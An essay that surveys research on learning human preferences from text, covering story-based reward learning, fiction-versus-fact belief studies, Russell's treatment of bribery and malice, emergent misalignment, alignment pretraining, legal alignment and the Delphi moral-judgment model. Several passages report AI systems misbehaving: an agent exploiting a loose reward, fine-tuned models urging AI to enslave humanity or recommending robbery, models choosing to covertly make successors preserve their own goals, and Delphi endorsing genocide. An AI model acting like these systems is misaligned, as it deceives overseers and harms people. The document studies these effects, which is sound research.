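Language models seem to correct for reporting bias only in part. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested the models of the time in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). The models were better than raw counts at recognising that common but rarely mentioned things are plausible, apparently because they generalise from similar cases. But they also overestimated very rare things, which made that part of the bias worse. Those models were tiny by present standards. A current model is unlikely to predict that people hardly ever arrive on time,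 but it could still misjudge how much ordinary people care about things that writers find dull.

### Machines that learned from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison tried to teach machines acceptable behaviour from stories. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes their system, Quixote. They used 60 short accounts, written by paid online workers, of how a bank robbery typically goes. They asked for typical stories because published ones are unusual.

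Quixote first grouped sentences that described the same event and worked out the orders in which events could happen. This gave about 350,000 possible plots, most of them small rearrangements of one another. It then matched the events to the 97 actions available in a simulated bank and arranged the plots as a branching tree. An action that moved the story along the tree earned up to 2 points, depending on how closely it matched the event, and any other action lost 1 point. Quixote used these rewards to train an agent by reinforcement learning.

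Without the stories, a program that earned points whenever John left with the money had him walk in, open the till, take the cash and leave without dealing with anyone. With the stories, and with people matching the events to actions by hand, he carried out a robbery that followed one of the plots. When the program did the matching itself and accepted loose matches, it counted showing Sally the gun as a match for many different events, so it was rewarded for doing that again and again.

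Quixote therefore learned from stories about robbery to commit a robbery properly. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), gives a more appealing example, in which a robot sent to fetch a prescription learns to wait in line and pay even though robbing the pharmacy would be quicker. According to the announcement, Quixote is rewarded for acting like the protagonist. That works if the protagonist is a polite customer, but in the bank stories the protagonist is John, the robber. The system did not try to infer what John wanted or whether anyone approved of him. It turned a set of stories into a fixed reward function, a use of the record that Russell warns against. Riedl called the technique a primitive first step towards moral reasoning.

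The next experiments used stories written with the good and bad behaviour already marked. *Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained language models on half of the sentences to tell which boy each one described. BERT, a small language model from Google, got 61% of the other half right before this training and 91% after it. Twenty people who tried the same task scored 82%.

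Frazier and colleagues also tested the trained models on events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and on summaries of science fiction, to see whether what they had learned carried over. BERT scored 74% on *Plotto*, but the published figures imply that a program that always gave the same answer would have done just as well, because about 74% of the events belonged to one category. BERT's answers did correlate weakly with the right ones (0.34, where 1 is perfect), so it had learned something. Its score rose to 84% after some training on *Plotto* itself. On the science fiction, the best model scored 73% without extra training, compared with about 63% for always giving the more common answer. These tests were also easier than real fiction, because the researchers had removed overtly racist or misogynistic plots and events on which their raters disagreed.

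The same group released the corpus with 819 of the pictures in 2025 (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*). A retrained BERT reached 94% on the text. A program that judged only whether a sentence sounded positive or negative got 62%, so BERT must have learned more than tone. It still had trouble with the case of a boy who breaks his father's camera and apologises, where the accident is bad and the apology is good.

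People agreed much less about why an action was right or wrong. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the principle behind a strip from a list of 13, such as patience or humility. Their first choice matched the official answer 14% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing and 32% for the best model. For the 2025 release, three people labelled each of 400 strips from a list of 27 values, and their agreement was only moderate. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for two suggestions per strip. In a sample of 100, reviewers accepted at least one suggestion 93% of the time but both only 61% of the time. A machine needs the reason an action was wrong to work out what to do in a new situation, so agreement that Goofus was wrong is of limited use.

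Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that the Goofus and Gallant strip reflects Western, and specifically American, values. They would retrain the models on other cultures' stories if someone found equally well-labelled ones. Adults also write the strip to teach children to behave well, so Gallant shows what parents wish their children would do. Goofus's behaviour, such as taking the biggest slice, is probably better evidence of what children want.

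### Do language models keep fiction apart from fact?

Developers now train language models on large amounts of fiction. Roland and So cite a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. They also compared a version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels, and found that the novels significantly affected how the model produced characters. The model had learned from fictional characters what plausible people are like. Whether that is harmful depends partly on whether the model can tell fiction from factual writing.

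Models can learn from ordinary training that some sources deserve more trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias was. Every statement began with one of two random strings of letters, one used only for true statements and the other only for false ones. The model could learn this difference only from separate questions and answers about the same people. The researchers then trained it on new statements without any matching questions and answers, and it learned more from those that began with the reliable string.

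The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. However, the model also learned some of the false statements, and in one test it learned better from a string it had never seen before than from the reliable one. Still, the result suggests that a model might learn to rely on fiction only for the kinds of predictions it helps with, though the experiment did not test this. For example, Austen's characters help predict how a proud man will take an insult, but not what an encyclopedia's list of English landowners will contain.

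Labelling a text as false may not stop a model from believing it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tens of thousands of artificial documents that took a false claim for granted, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The models often treated such claims as knowledge and used them in tasks such as writing software for an oven. Labelling the documents as false reduced belief only when the claim was outrageous, such as a wrong law of gravity. Telling the model to pretend that the documents were true did stop the belief from forming. Fiction is closer to this kind of pretending, because readers of a novel pretend that its story is true. But a passage copied onto a web page may have lost the title page that identifies it as fiction.

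Models can recognise famous fiction as fiction. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked a small model whether various things were real or fictional. Its score was the average probability of "real" it gave to real things minus the average it gave to fictional ones, so a perfect score would be 1. With well-known inventions such as Hogwarts, the model scored 0.992. Training it on documents about a single false fact made it worse at recognising unfamiliar made-up names, such as the Ondari River. This makes sense, since plenty of other text discusses Hogwarts as fiction and none discusses the Ondari River.

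An obscure realistic novel is the easiest kind of fiction to mistake for a memoir. This mistake often does little harm when the aim is to learn preferences, because competent novelists give their characters wants that readers recognise. It does more harm where genre conventions replace observation. For example, a machine that treated romance novels as factual reports would learn to predict a happy marriage from intense dislike at first meeting.

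## What would a machine learn from accounts of wrongdoing?

Much of the written record describes people cheating, robbing and killing one another. A machine that reads it will learn how people do these things, and many people fear that it will then do them too. Russell replies that criminologists do not become criminals. This argument works well for the machine he wants to build but less well for a language model, which starts by imitating the text.

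### The official who takes bribes

On page 179 of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. Russell argues that a machine observing him would learn that he badly wants his children to do well, as many parents do, and would not learn to take bribes itself. It would look for ways to help him that don't make anyone else worse off. In his TED talk, Russell gave a more everyday example, about people who take food from the fridge at night. A robot that understood the urge would not copy it, and might help them resist it.

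Suppose a machine reads about the official in a local newspaper and gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses: he values bribes for their own sake, perhaps because he enjoys making people pay, or he values schooling and lacks the money for it. Both hypotheses predict the bribes equally well, so reading about another hundred bribes would not change these probabilities.

Then the official's salary rises and he stops taking bribes. The probability of this is perhaps 0.1 if he values bribes as such and 0.8 if he only needed the school fees. Multiplying by the priors of 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.40, so the probability that he wanted the schooling rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. But if an auditor arrived in the same month as the pay rise, the probability that he would stop even if he valued bribes as such is perhaps 0.7. The machine should then assign a probability of only about 0.53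 to the schooling hypothesis.

Victims' complaints add evidence about other people's preferences. A builder who pays the bribe has in a sense chosen to, and his financial records show only that the permit was worth more to him than the money. His angry letter to the newspaper shows that he wanted the permit without the bribe. If a court later jails the official, the trial is evidence that other people minded too, at least enough to pay for a prosecution. The official's willingness to risk prison is also some evidence of how badly he wanted the money.

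The complaints affect what the machine should do. Suppose university gives the official and his family 10 units of well-being, and the bribes take 15 from the builders. A machine that had read only about the payments might mistake them for gifts and conclude that arranging more would do no harm. Once it knows about the builders' loss, it can work out that the bribes leave people 5 units worse off overall. A scholarship that takes 4 units from taxpayers would leave people 6 units better off, so the machine can prefer it without a rule against bribery.

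However, if the bribes cost the builders only 8 and nobody offered scholarships, the same arithmetic would favour the bribes by 2. The machine would reject them only if it also counted less obvious harms, such as the danger to people living in a building that should not have received a permit. Russell's example is reassuring partly because the official wants something harmless and there is a harmless way to get it.

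### People who want others to suffer

In an online discussion titled *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a reader of Russell's book objected that Russell never explains why a machine that learned from human behaviour would not learn to lie, steal and cheat. Others replied that people mostly do these things as a means to ordinary ends, and that a machine can know what people do without being inclined to do it. The reader agreed with much of this but objected that the ends can be bad too. If we need law and morality to decide which preferences a machine should serve, then human behaviour is not the machine's only source of guidance.

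Russell does discuss bad ends, on pages 228 to 231. He uses a simple model in which Alice cares about her own well-being and, to some degree, about Bob's:

Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + C × Bob's well-being

If C is positive, Alice is kind, and if it is zero, she is completely selfish. If it is negative, she gains from Bob's suffering even when it brings her nothing else. Russell calls this negative altruism.

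If a machine maximises the sum of everyone's utility and Bob cares only about himself, his well-being has a total weight of 1 + C, where 1 comes from his own utility and C from Alice's. If C is −0.5, the machine gives his well-being half the normal weight. If C is below −1, it should hurt him to please her. Few people hate anyone that much, but milder dislikes add up, and the historical record has plenty of villages where many people disliked the same neighbour. If ten neighbours each have a C of −0.2 towards Bob, his weight is 1 − 2 = −1, and the machine would join in persecuting him.

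The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving such preferences out of the sum. In a passage Russell quotes, he argued that goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help that person hurt another. Replacing every negative C with zero would restore Bob's weight to 1. A more cautious designer might count malice at a quarter of its strength, giving Bob a weight of 0.5 and less protection than his neighbours. Russell thinks designers can reasonably discount malice, if they do so cautiously.

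Envy is much more common than sadism and harder to remove. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. In Russell's model, envy works roughly the same way as sadism, since an envious person gains whenever the other person loses.

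Envy can also be hard to detect in someone who cares about the person she envies. Suppose Alice gives Bob's well-being a weight of 0.5, but loses 0.25 units of utility for every unit by which his well-being exceeds hers. As long as he is ahead, her utility equals 1.25 × (her well-being + 0.2 × his), so she will make the same choices as a woman who feels no envy and gives Bob a weight of 0.2. A machine designed to ignore envy would have to treat the two women differently, but could not tell them apart by their choices. Alice's diary might help if she wrote that she was proud of Bob's promotion and had cried about it all evening. Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem, so a machine that ignored them might do damage.

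Harsanyi's rule would also exclude some preferences that many people would consider legitimate. The builder who wants the corrupt official in prison wants him to suffer, and Harsanyi's list of preferences to ignore includes resentment. A machine that followed the rule could count the builder's interest in not paying another bribe, but not his satisfaction at seeing the official punished. Somebody has to decide which wishes to harm others are malicious, and the machine cannot settle this by counting how many people have them.

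Russell adds that a suitably designed machine would not behave like sadistic demons even if it were learning their preferences. But a machine that faithfully served the demons could do terrible things without resembling them. The criminologist comparison addresses the worry that a machine would copy the wrongdoers it learns from, but preventing it from serving their malice requires a decision to discount some preferences.

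### When the machine learns by imitation

Unlike Russell's machine, which has its objective before it reads anything, a base model has no objective separate from the text. If it trains on a letter in which the official tells a colleague, "The envelope was thin, so I told him his permit would take another year", it learns to produce the end of that sentence when given the beginning.

A language model trained on the written record learns to imitate crooks, their victims and judges as well as describe them, much as an actor learns parts. Being able to play a crook doesn't make the model one, but its behavior depends on which part it is playing. Russell himself has since argued that imitation passes human goals on to the machine. Developers use post-training to make the model play a helpful assistant, and researchers have tested how easily it slips into another part.

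In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which had already been through post-training, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published paper (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical thoughts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and Nature Asia reports that they also found it in a model from Alibaba.

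*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training on correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. When GPT-4o had been trained on bad car advice and was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

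To find out why, Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside the model that grew stronger after the training. In ordinary web text, the most important pattern was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other patterns corresponded to sarcasm and fan fiction. A reasoning model that had been rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" in its written reasoning.

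Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining, including bad ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. This resembles the inference about the official, except that the model takes on the character it infers. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.01 that it is playing a villain, and that villains give dangerous advice about brakes half the time, while honest mechanics do so once in a thousand answers. One piece of dangerous advice would raise the probability of the villain to 0.83. A villain would also give bad answers about banks and the future of humanity, so the bad behaviour spreads. Real training adjusts a model more gradually, but the analogy explains why training on bad advice about brakes can affect answers about money.

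*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence that the bad character is present in a model before narrow training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) still found the effect. Models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

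Still, the bad character is fairly easy to remove. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored the model they had trained on insecure code. When the training data mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only when the bad ones made up at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, with a rate of 18%.

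None of these experiments shows that training a model on text about villains makes it behave like one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind misalignment in four smaller models. Many of these documents were about villainous characters, domination and abuse, including first-person accounts by people who had been abused.

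Vetter and colleagues then trained three of the models on the documents, presented as answers to questions. Misaligned answers never exceeded 5%, and the more heavily trained models often became incoherent. When the researchers had another model write new questions and answers based on the same documents, up to 11% of the answers were misaligned, and the models mostly stayed coherent. Material based on random documents had a weaker effect. One interpretation is that models learn about villains in pretraining, and the artificial conversations teach them that the assistant is one. But web pages make strange answers to questions, so the human-written text may have produced less misalignment partly because of its format.

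### Adding bad text to pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the data a model is trained on from the start, before any fine-tuning. They trained a series of small models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the total. They then had the models continue thousands of prompts, many about minority groups, and scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100.

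Without further treatment, the abusive text made the models worse. On one set of prompts, the average toxicity score was 41 for the model trained only on clean text and 50 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text. But the 4chan model was easier to improve. When the researchers used their mildest setting to weaken the internal activity associated with toxicity, its score fell to 16, while the clean model's fell only to 36. A common kind of post-training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the 4chan model's score to 27 and the clean model's to 39. The benefit generally shrank when more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan.

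Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so a concept that is rare in its training data becomes entangled with unrelated ones. If the data contains little abuse, suppressing abuse will also suppress other things. With more examples, the model represents abuse more distinctly, and its developers can remove it with less damage. This fits Russell's idea that knowing about bad behaviour can help a machine avoid it, although here the knowledge helped only after someone intervened. The experiment also used small models and measured offensive language, so a polite letter arranging a bribe would have scored close to zero.

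In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what language models learn from accounts of misbehaviour by AI systems like themselves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

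The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one, it had to design its own successor, and could either make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly make it preserve its own. On questions that matched the situations in the artificial documents, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

| What the model read about AI | Matching questions | New questions |
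|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good examples therefore had a large effect and the bad ones a small one, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to new situations. Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained only on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. After post-training, the model given extra stories of bad AI behaviour behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with abuse.

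A choice between two written options is a crude test, and a model may pick the good one without behaving well in a long task. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The results concern stories about AI, which describe how the character the model will play usually behaves. A story about a corrupt official is about somebody else, so it may well have less influence, but Tice and colleagues did not test this.

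### Removing, labelling or adding

The simplest remedy is to remove accounts of wrongdoing before training. In the alignment pretraining experiment, removing text about AI helped, but much less than adding good examples to unfiltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered text hardly ever showed an AI facing a serious decision, so the model learned little about why the tempting option was wrong. Li and colleagues cite a finding that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

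Filtering out accounts of wrongdoing would be a greater loss still for a machine meant to learn about human preferences. A filter that deleted stories of corruption would delete the builder's complaint along with the bribe, and the machine would not learn that people object to bribing officials. Filtering out other wrongdoing would likewise delete much of the testimony of slaves, prisoners and abused children. Removal makes more sense for text whose main use is to help someone do harm. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

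Developers can instead keep the text and label it. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, adding either a toxicity score to each passage or a sentence saying whether the passage was toxic. After training, they used the harmless label to prompt the models for text. Toxicity fell from 41 to 22 and 19, respectively, on one set of prompts, but only from 31 to 28 and 30 on another. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, which Li and colleagues attribute to the artificial labels.

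A toxicity label also doesn't record who was hurt, what the wrongdoer wanted or whether anyone objected. A program that scores words can give a victim's account of abuse the same label as the abuse itself. But labels have the advantage of leaving the original words intact.

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose having existing language models rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator who comments on what it reads. Given the biography of a scientist who falsified data, for instance, the narrator would remark that one lie required more lies and that the fraud damaged public trust in research. They hope that values learned together with facts would be harder to remove later. They present no experiments and acknowledge that developers would have to commit to a set of values at the outset and rewrite an enormous amount of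 text.

The rewriting would also damage the record as evidence. If a slave trader's letter discusses prices without apology, the omission shows what he expected his reader to accept. A version in which the narrator condemns him on every line teaches the model better morals but hides that fact. Developers could reduce the damage by keeping the commentary clearly separate from the letter, so the model could still learn what the trader wrote and what his correspondents thought of it.

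Adding good examples leaves the existing text unchanged and does relatively little harm to a model's abilities. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The examples worked nearly as well when they were confined to the last 1% of pretraining, so developers could add them to a model they had already built. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) also reported benefits from stories of AIs behaving well. But whoever commissions such examples decides what they teach, and the same method could teach a model to serve a dictator. The examples are instructions about how an assistant should behave, and a machine that counted them as part of the human record would overestimate how often people resist temptation.

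## Do laws and recorded moral judgments show what people want?

Laws and recorded moral judgments are better evidence than narrative of what people will not tolerate from one another, but worse evidence of what they want for themselves. Statutes, court rulings, advice columns and forum votes on who was in the wrong all state approval or disapproval outright. A criminal code can show whether people are for or against murder, while frequent mentions of murder in stories and news can't. But a verdict usually leaves out details that a novelist would include, such as why the culprit was tempted.

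### The case for law

Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that democratic law is the most legitimate record of a society's values that a machine could learn from. Legislators who misjudge voters can lose their jobs, so they have a reason to find out what voters think. Nay quotes a description of legislation as "a handy aggregation of the polling data". He adds that opinion polls cover only mainstream issues and that their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

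Courts then test the law on real disputes. A statute may require drivers to take reasonable care, and a century of cases shows what that has meant in fog, on ice and outside a school. Legislatures also revise laws when opinion changes, whereas nobody has the authority to revise an ethical theory on everyone's behalf. Nay suggests that a machine could treat the drafting and amendment of a statute as a series of decisions and infer the public's reward function from them, which would be inverse reinforcement learning applied to a legislature.

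Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on building AI systems that follow legal rules and use lawyers' methods of interpretation in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They note that legislatures and courts work in public, at least in principle, while companies decide how their models should behave with little outside scrutiny. For example, Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. But much of this research is about obeying the law, which a machine can do without learning anything about people, just as a self-driving car can keep to a speed limit without learning that pedestrians are afraid of cars.

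To use a law as evidence of what people want, a machine has to infer why legislators passed it. One of Nay's examples is a ban on using a phone while driving, which suggests that legislators thought this was dangerous. It also suggests that many drivers were doing it, because legislatures rarely ban what nobody wants to do. Often the same person wants to read her own messages while driving and wants other drivers not to read theirs.

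The wording of a law can also overstate what its makers wanted. Kolt and colleagues note that legislators write laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that refused to break the speed limit on the way to hospital would be applying the law more strictly than either the public or the lawmakers want.

### A law against helping people escape

In 1850, the United States Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act, which helped slaveholders recover people who had escaped to free states. Anyone who hid a fugitive or obstructed an arrest faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. The act commanded "all good citizens" to help with captures when called upon. Federal commissioners heard the cases, and the accused fugitive could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone back and $5 for letting them go.

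The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was part of a bargain in which southern politicians accepted California as a free state, so support for it shows what politicians would tolerate as part of a deal. A machine that treated the act as polling data would instead infer that Americans wanted fugitives returned. Enslaved people had no vote, but the Constitution counted three-fifths of them when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave more power to the states that held them in slavery. Their preferences would have had zero weight if they had simply been left out of the count, but counting them this way came closer to giving those preferences a negative weight.

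The penalties in the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 are better evidence of what people wanted than the vote that passed it. Congress had no reason to threaten people with prison for hiding fugitives unless people were hiding them, and nobody needs to hide a person who is content to go back. The act also commanded "all good citizens" to help enforce it, which suggests that lawmakers expected many to be reluctant. The fees are harder to interpret. Commissioners received $10 for sending someone back and $5 for releasing them. Defenders of the act said that sending someone back took more paperwork, while opponents called the extra $5 a bribe, and the text doesn't show who was right. Still, readers who ask why each clause was necessary can learn that enslaved people wanted to leave and that some northerners wanted to help them, even though the act demanded nearly the opposite.

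Inferring desires from prohibitions has limits. A prohibition shows that somebody wanted to do the forbidden thing, or that lawmakers feared somebody did, but not how many people wanted to or how badly. Legislatures also copy old laws and forget to repeal them.

Nay concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power". Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system clearly would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. They find it harder to say what it should do about, for example, a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. A system that chose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, so they suggest international human rights as one possible standard. Unjust laws are not labeled as such in the statute book, so a machine trying to learn preferences needs other evidence, such as any surviving testimony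 from people who lived under them.

The law allows most of the things people mind. Kolt and colleagues describe law as a lower bound that encodes only a small part of a community's values. In Russell's example, the father who missed dinner broke no law, and only his daughter's diary shows that his absence mattered.

### Verdicts from strangers

Advice columns and forums cover everyday conduct, such as missing a dinner. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. Researchers have built several datasets from these posts. One, Scruples, contains 32,000 real-life anecdotes with the community's verdicts. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, explain that it also contains dilemmas, each a pair of actions from which paid online workers picked the less ethical. Another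 dataset, Social Chemistry 101, took many of its situations from the same forum. Paid online workers wrote rules of thumb about them, each containing an action and a judgment of it.

Social Chemistry supplied most of the training data for Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a 2021 preprint, introduced Delphi, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. The researchers trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations that they had assembled, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases could reveal their underlying morals.

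Delphi gives answers of a few words, such as that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On examples it had not seen, its answers matched the workers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both now old models. Part of this gap is probably due to Delphi's training on the format, since GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the prompt included some examples.

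Delphi's failures are more informative. When the Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, visitors quickly got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. The institute added a disclaimer within days.

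Jiang and colleagues partly attribute their model's approval of genocide "for greater good" to a shortage of such cases in the training data. This is another example of reporting bias, because people ask a forum about things they are unsure of, such as whether to skip a cousin's wedding, and nobody needs to ask about genocide. A collection of verdicts therefore has the fewest examples of the judgments people agree on most strongly.

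To test Delphi for prejudice, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, most often when they were about poor or homeless people or others of low status. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned both that some people are denied their rights and that most people think they shouldn't be, and its answers reflected one or the other depending on whether the statement included "should". Further training on questions it had got wrong in public roughly halved both figures, but the researchers had to choose those questions.

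Delphi also wrongly labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, which is unsurprising since it learned mainly from educated white Americans. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had difficulty with unlawful acts, so it could not be trusted to supply the exceptions that statutes leave out. For example, being in a hurry does not excuse running a red light, but many people would accept an emergency as an excuse.

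Talat and colleagues object to building models that make moral judgments at all, and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce the opinions people held when they supplied its data. Ethics develops through argument and dissent, which averaging people's opinions can't replace. A system trained on the verdicts of slaveholders in 1850 could have predicted those verdicts with over 90% accuracy and condemned everyone who hid a fugitive slave. They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think, because answering "it's wrong" amounts to telling someone what to do.

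These are strong objections to using Delphi as an authority. They matter less if a machine treats the same data as a large survey of some American workers and weighs it with other evidence. A smaller complaint from the same critics, that the data mixes several kinds of statement, matters more for that purpose.

### Norms, judgments and preferences

Delphi's answer was "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant. As Talat and colleagues point out, the first answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a concern about health. Another of Delphi's outputs was that drinking soy milk is bad if you're allergic to soy, which is true but has little to do with morality. Talat and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the word "should". "Should I do my homework?" can be about your desires, your goals or the rules, and only in the last case could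 it be a question about ethics.

A norm is what a group demands of people, a judgment is what someone thinks is right, and a preference is what someone wants, all things considered. Suppose a Mormon woman loves the taste of coffee and no longer believes that drinking it is wrong, although her church's norm forbids it. She still prefers to go without it at home rather than upset her parents.

At home, a robot that knew only the norm would serve her the drink she wants, but not because she wants it. If she spent a month abroad by herself, the norm and her judgment would stay the same, but she might well want coffee every morning, and the robot would keep bringing her something else. Her brother might agree with the rule but drink coffee in secret and wish he could stop. A robot that served him whatever he reached for would not be doing what he wants either.

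Norms are still evidence of preferences, but mainly of preferences about how other people behave. If a village insists that everyone help with the harvest, most villagers probably want their neighbours to turn up, but the norm is much weaker evidence that any of them enjoys harvesting. A norm doesn't even show what people want from others if they enforce it only because they fear what others would say if they didn't, like the frightened citizens in Kuran's examples.

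### What a vote measures

Forum votes are easier to collect than written verdicts. Anthropic researchers used them to train reward models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). From the question-and-answer site StackExchange, they took 5.8 million pairs of answers in which one had a higher score than the other. An answer's score was

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

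An accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scores 4, the same as an answer with 15 upvotes that the asker did not accept. Acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the upvotes does. It is also a different kind of evidence from upvotes, because only the asker is certain to have had the problem.

The researchers added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. In each Wikipedia pair, the better version was the one an editor had restored after suspected vandalism. They then trained the models further on small sets of comparisons for other tasks, such as judging summaries. The earlier training on votes clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters when only 500 such comparisons were used, and helped less with 5,000.

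The votes worked best when the researchers marked the winner of each pair as good and the loser as bad. With 500 comparisons, this did about 5 percentage points better than teaching the models to rank the answers. The researchers suspect that a model often had to unlearn one forum's ranking before it could learn another's. If so, a rough sense of good and bad carries over from one forum to the next, but the members' finer preferences make the next forum harder to learn.

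In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange. They aimed for "a unified representation of human preferences". Training adjusts a model's scores so that Jeon and colleagues' formula for choices, with two options and β set to 1, predicts the votes. An answer that scores 2 points more than its rival should then win 88% of the time.

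As the number of votes grew, models of every size got better at rejecting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point. The largest also improved steadily at recognising correct answers to questions about mathematics, programming and other subjects. But more votes did not help models of any size predict which answer people or an AI judge liked better.

A smaller experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and tested how often it could pick the answer that users of a chatbot website had preferred. Guessing would score 50%. Training on Reddit votes gave 55.1%, Quora votes 60.2%, StackExchange votes 62.8%, and votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone 62.9%. Votes on proofs can't reveal much about how people want to live, so the model probably learned to recognize clear, correct answers, which chatbot users also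 appreciate.

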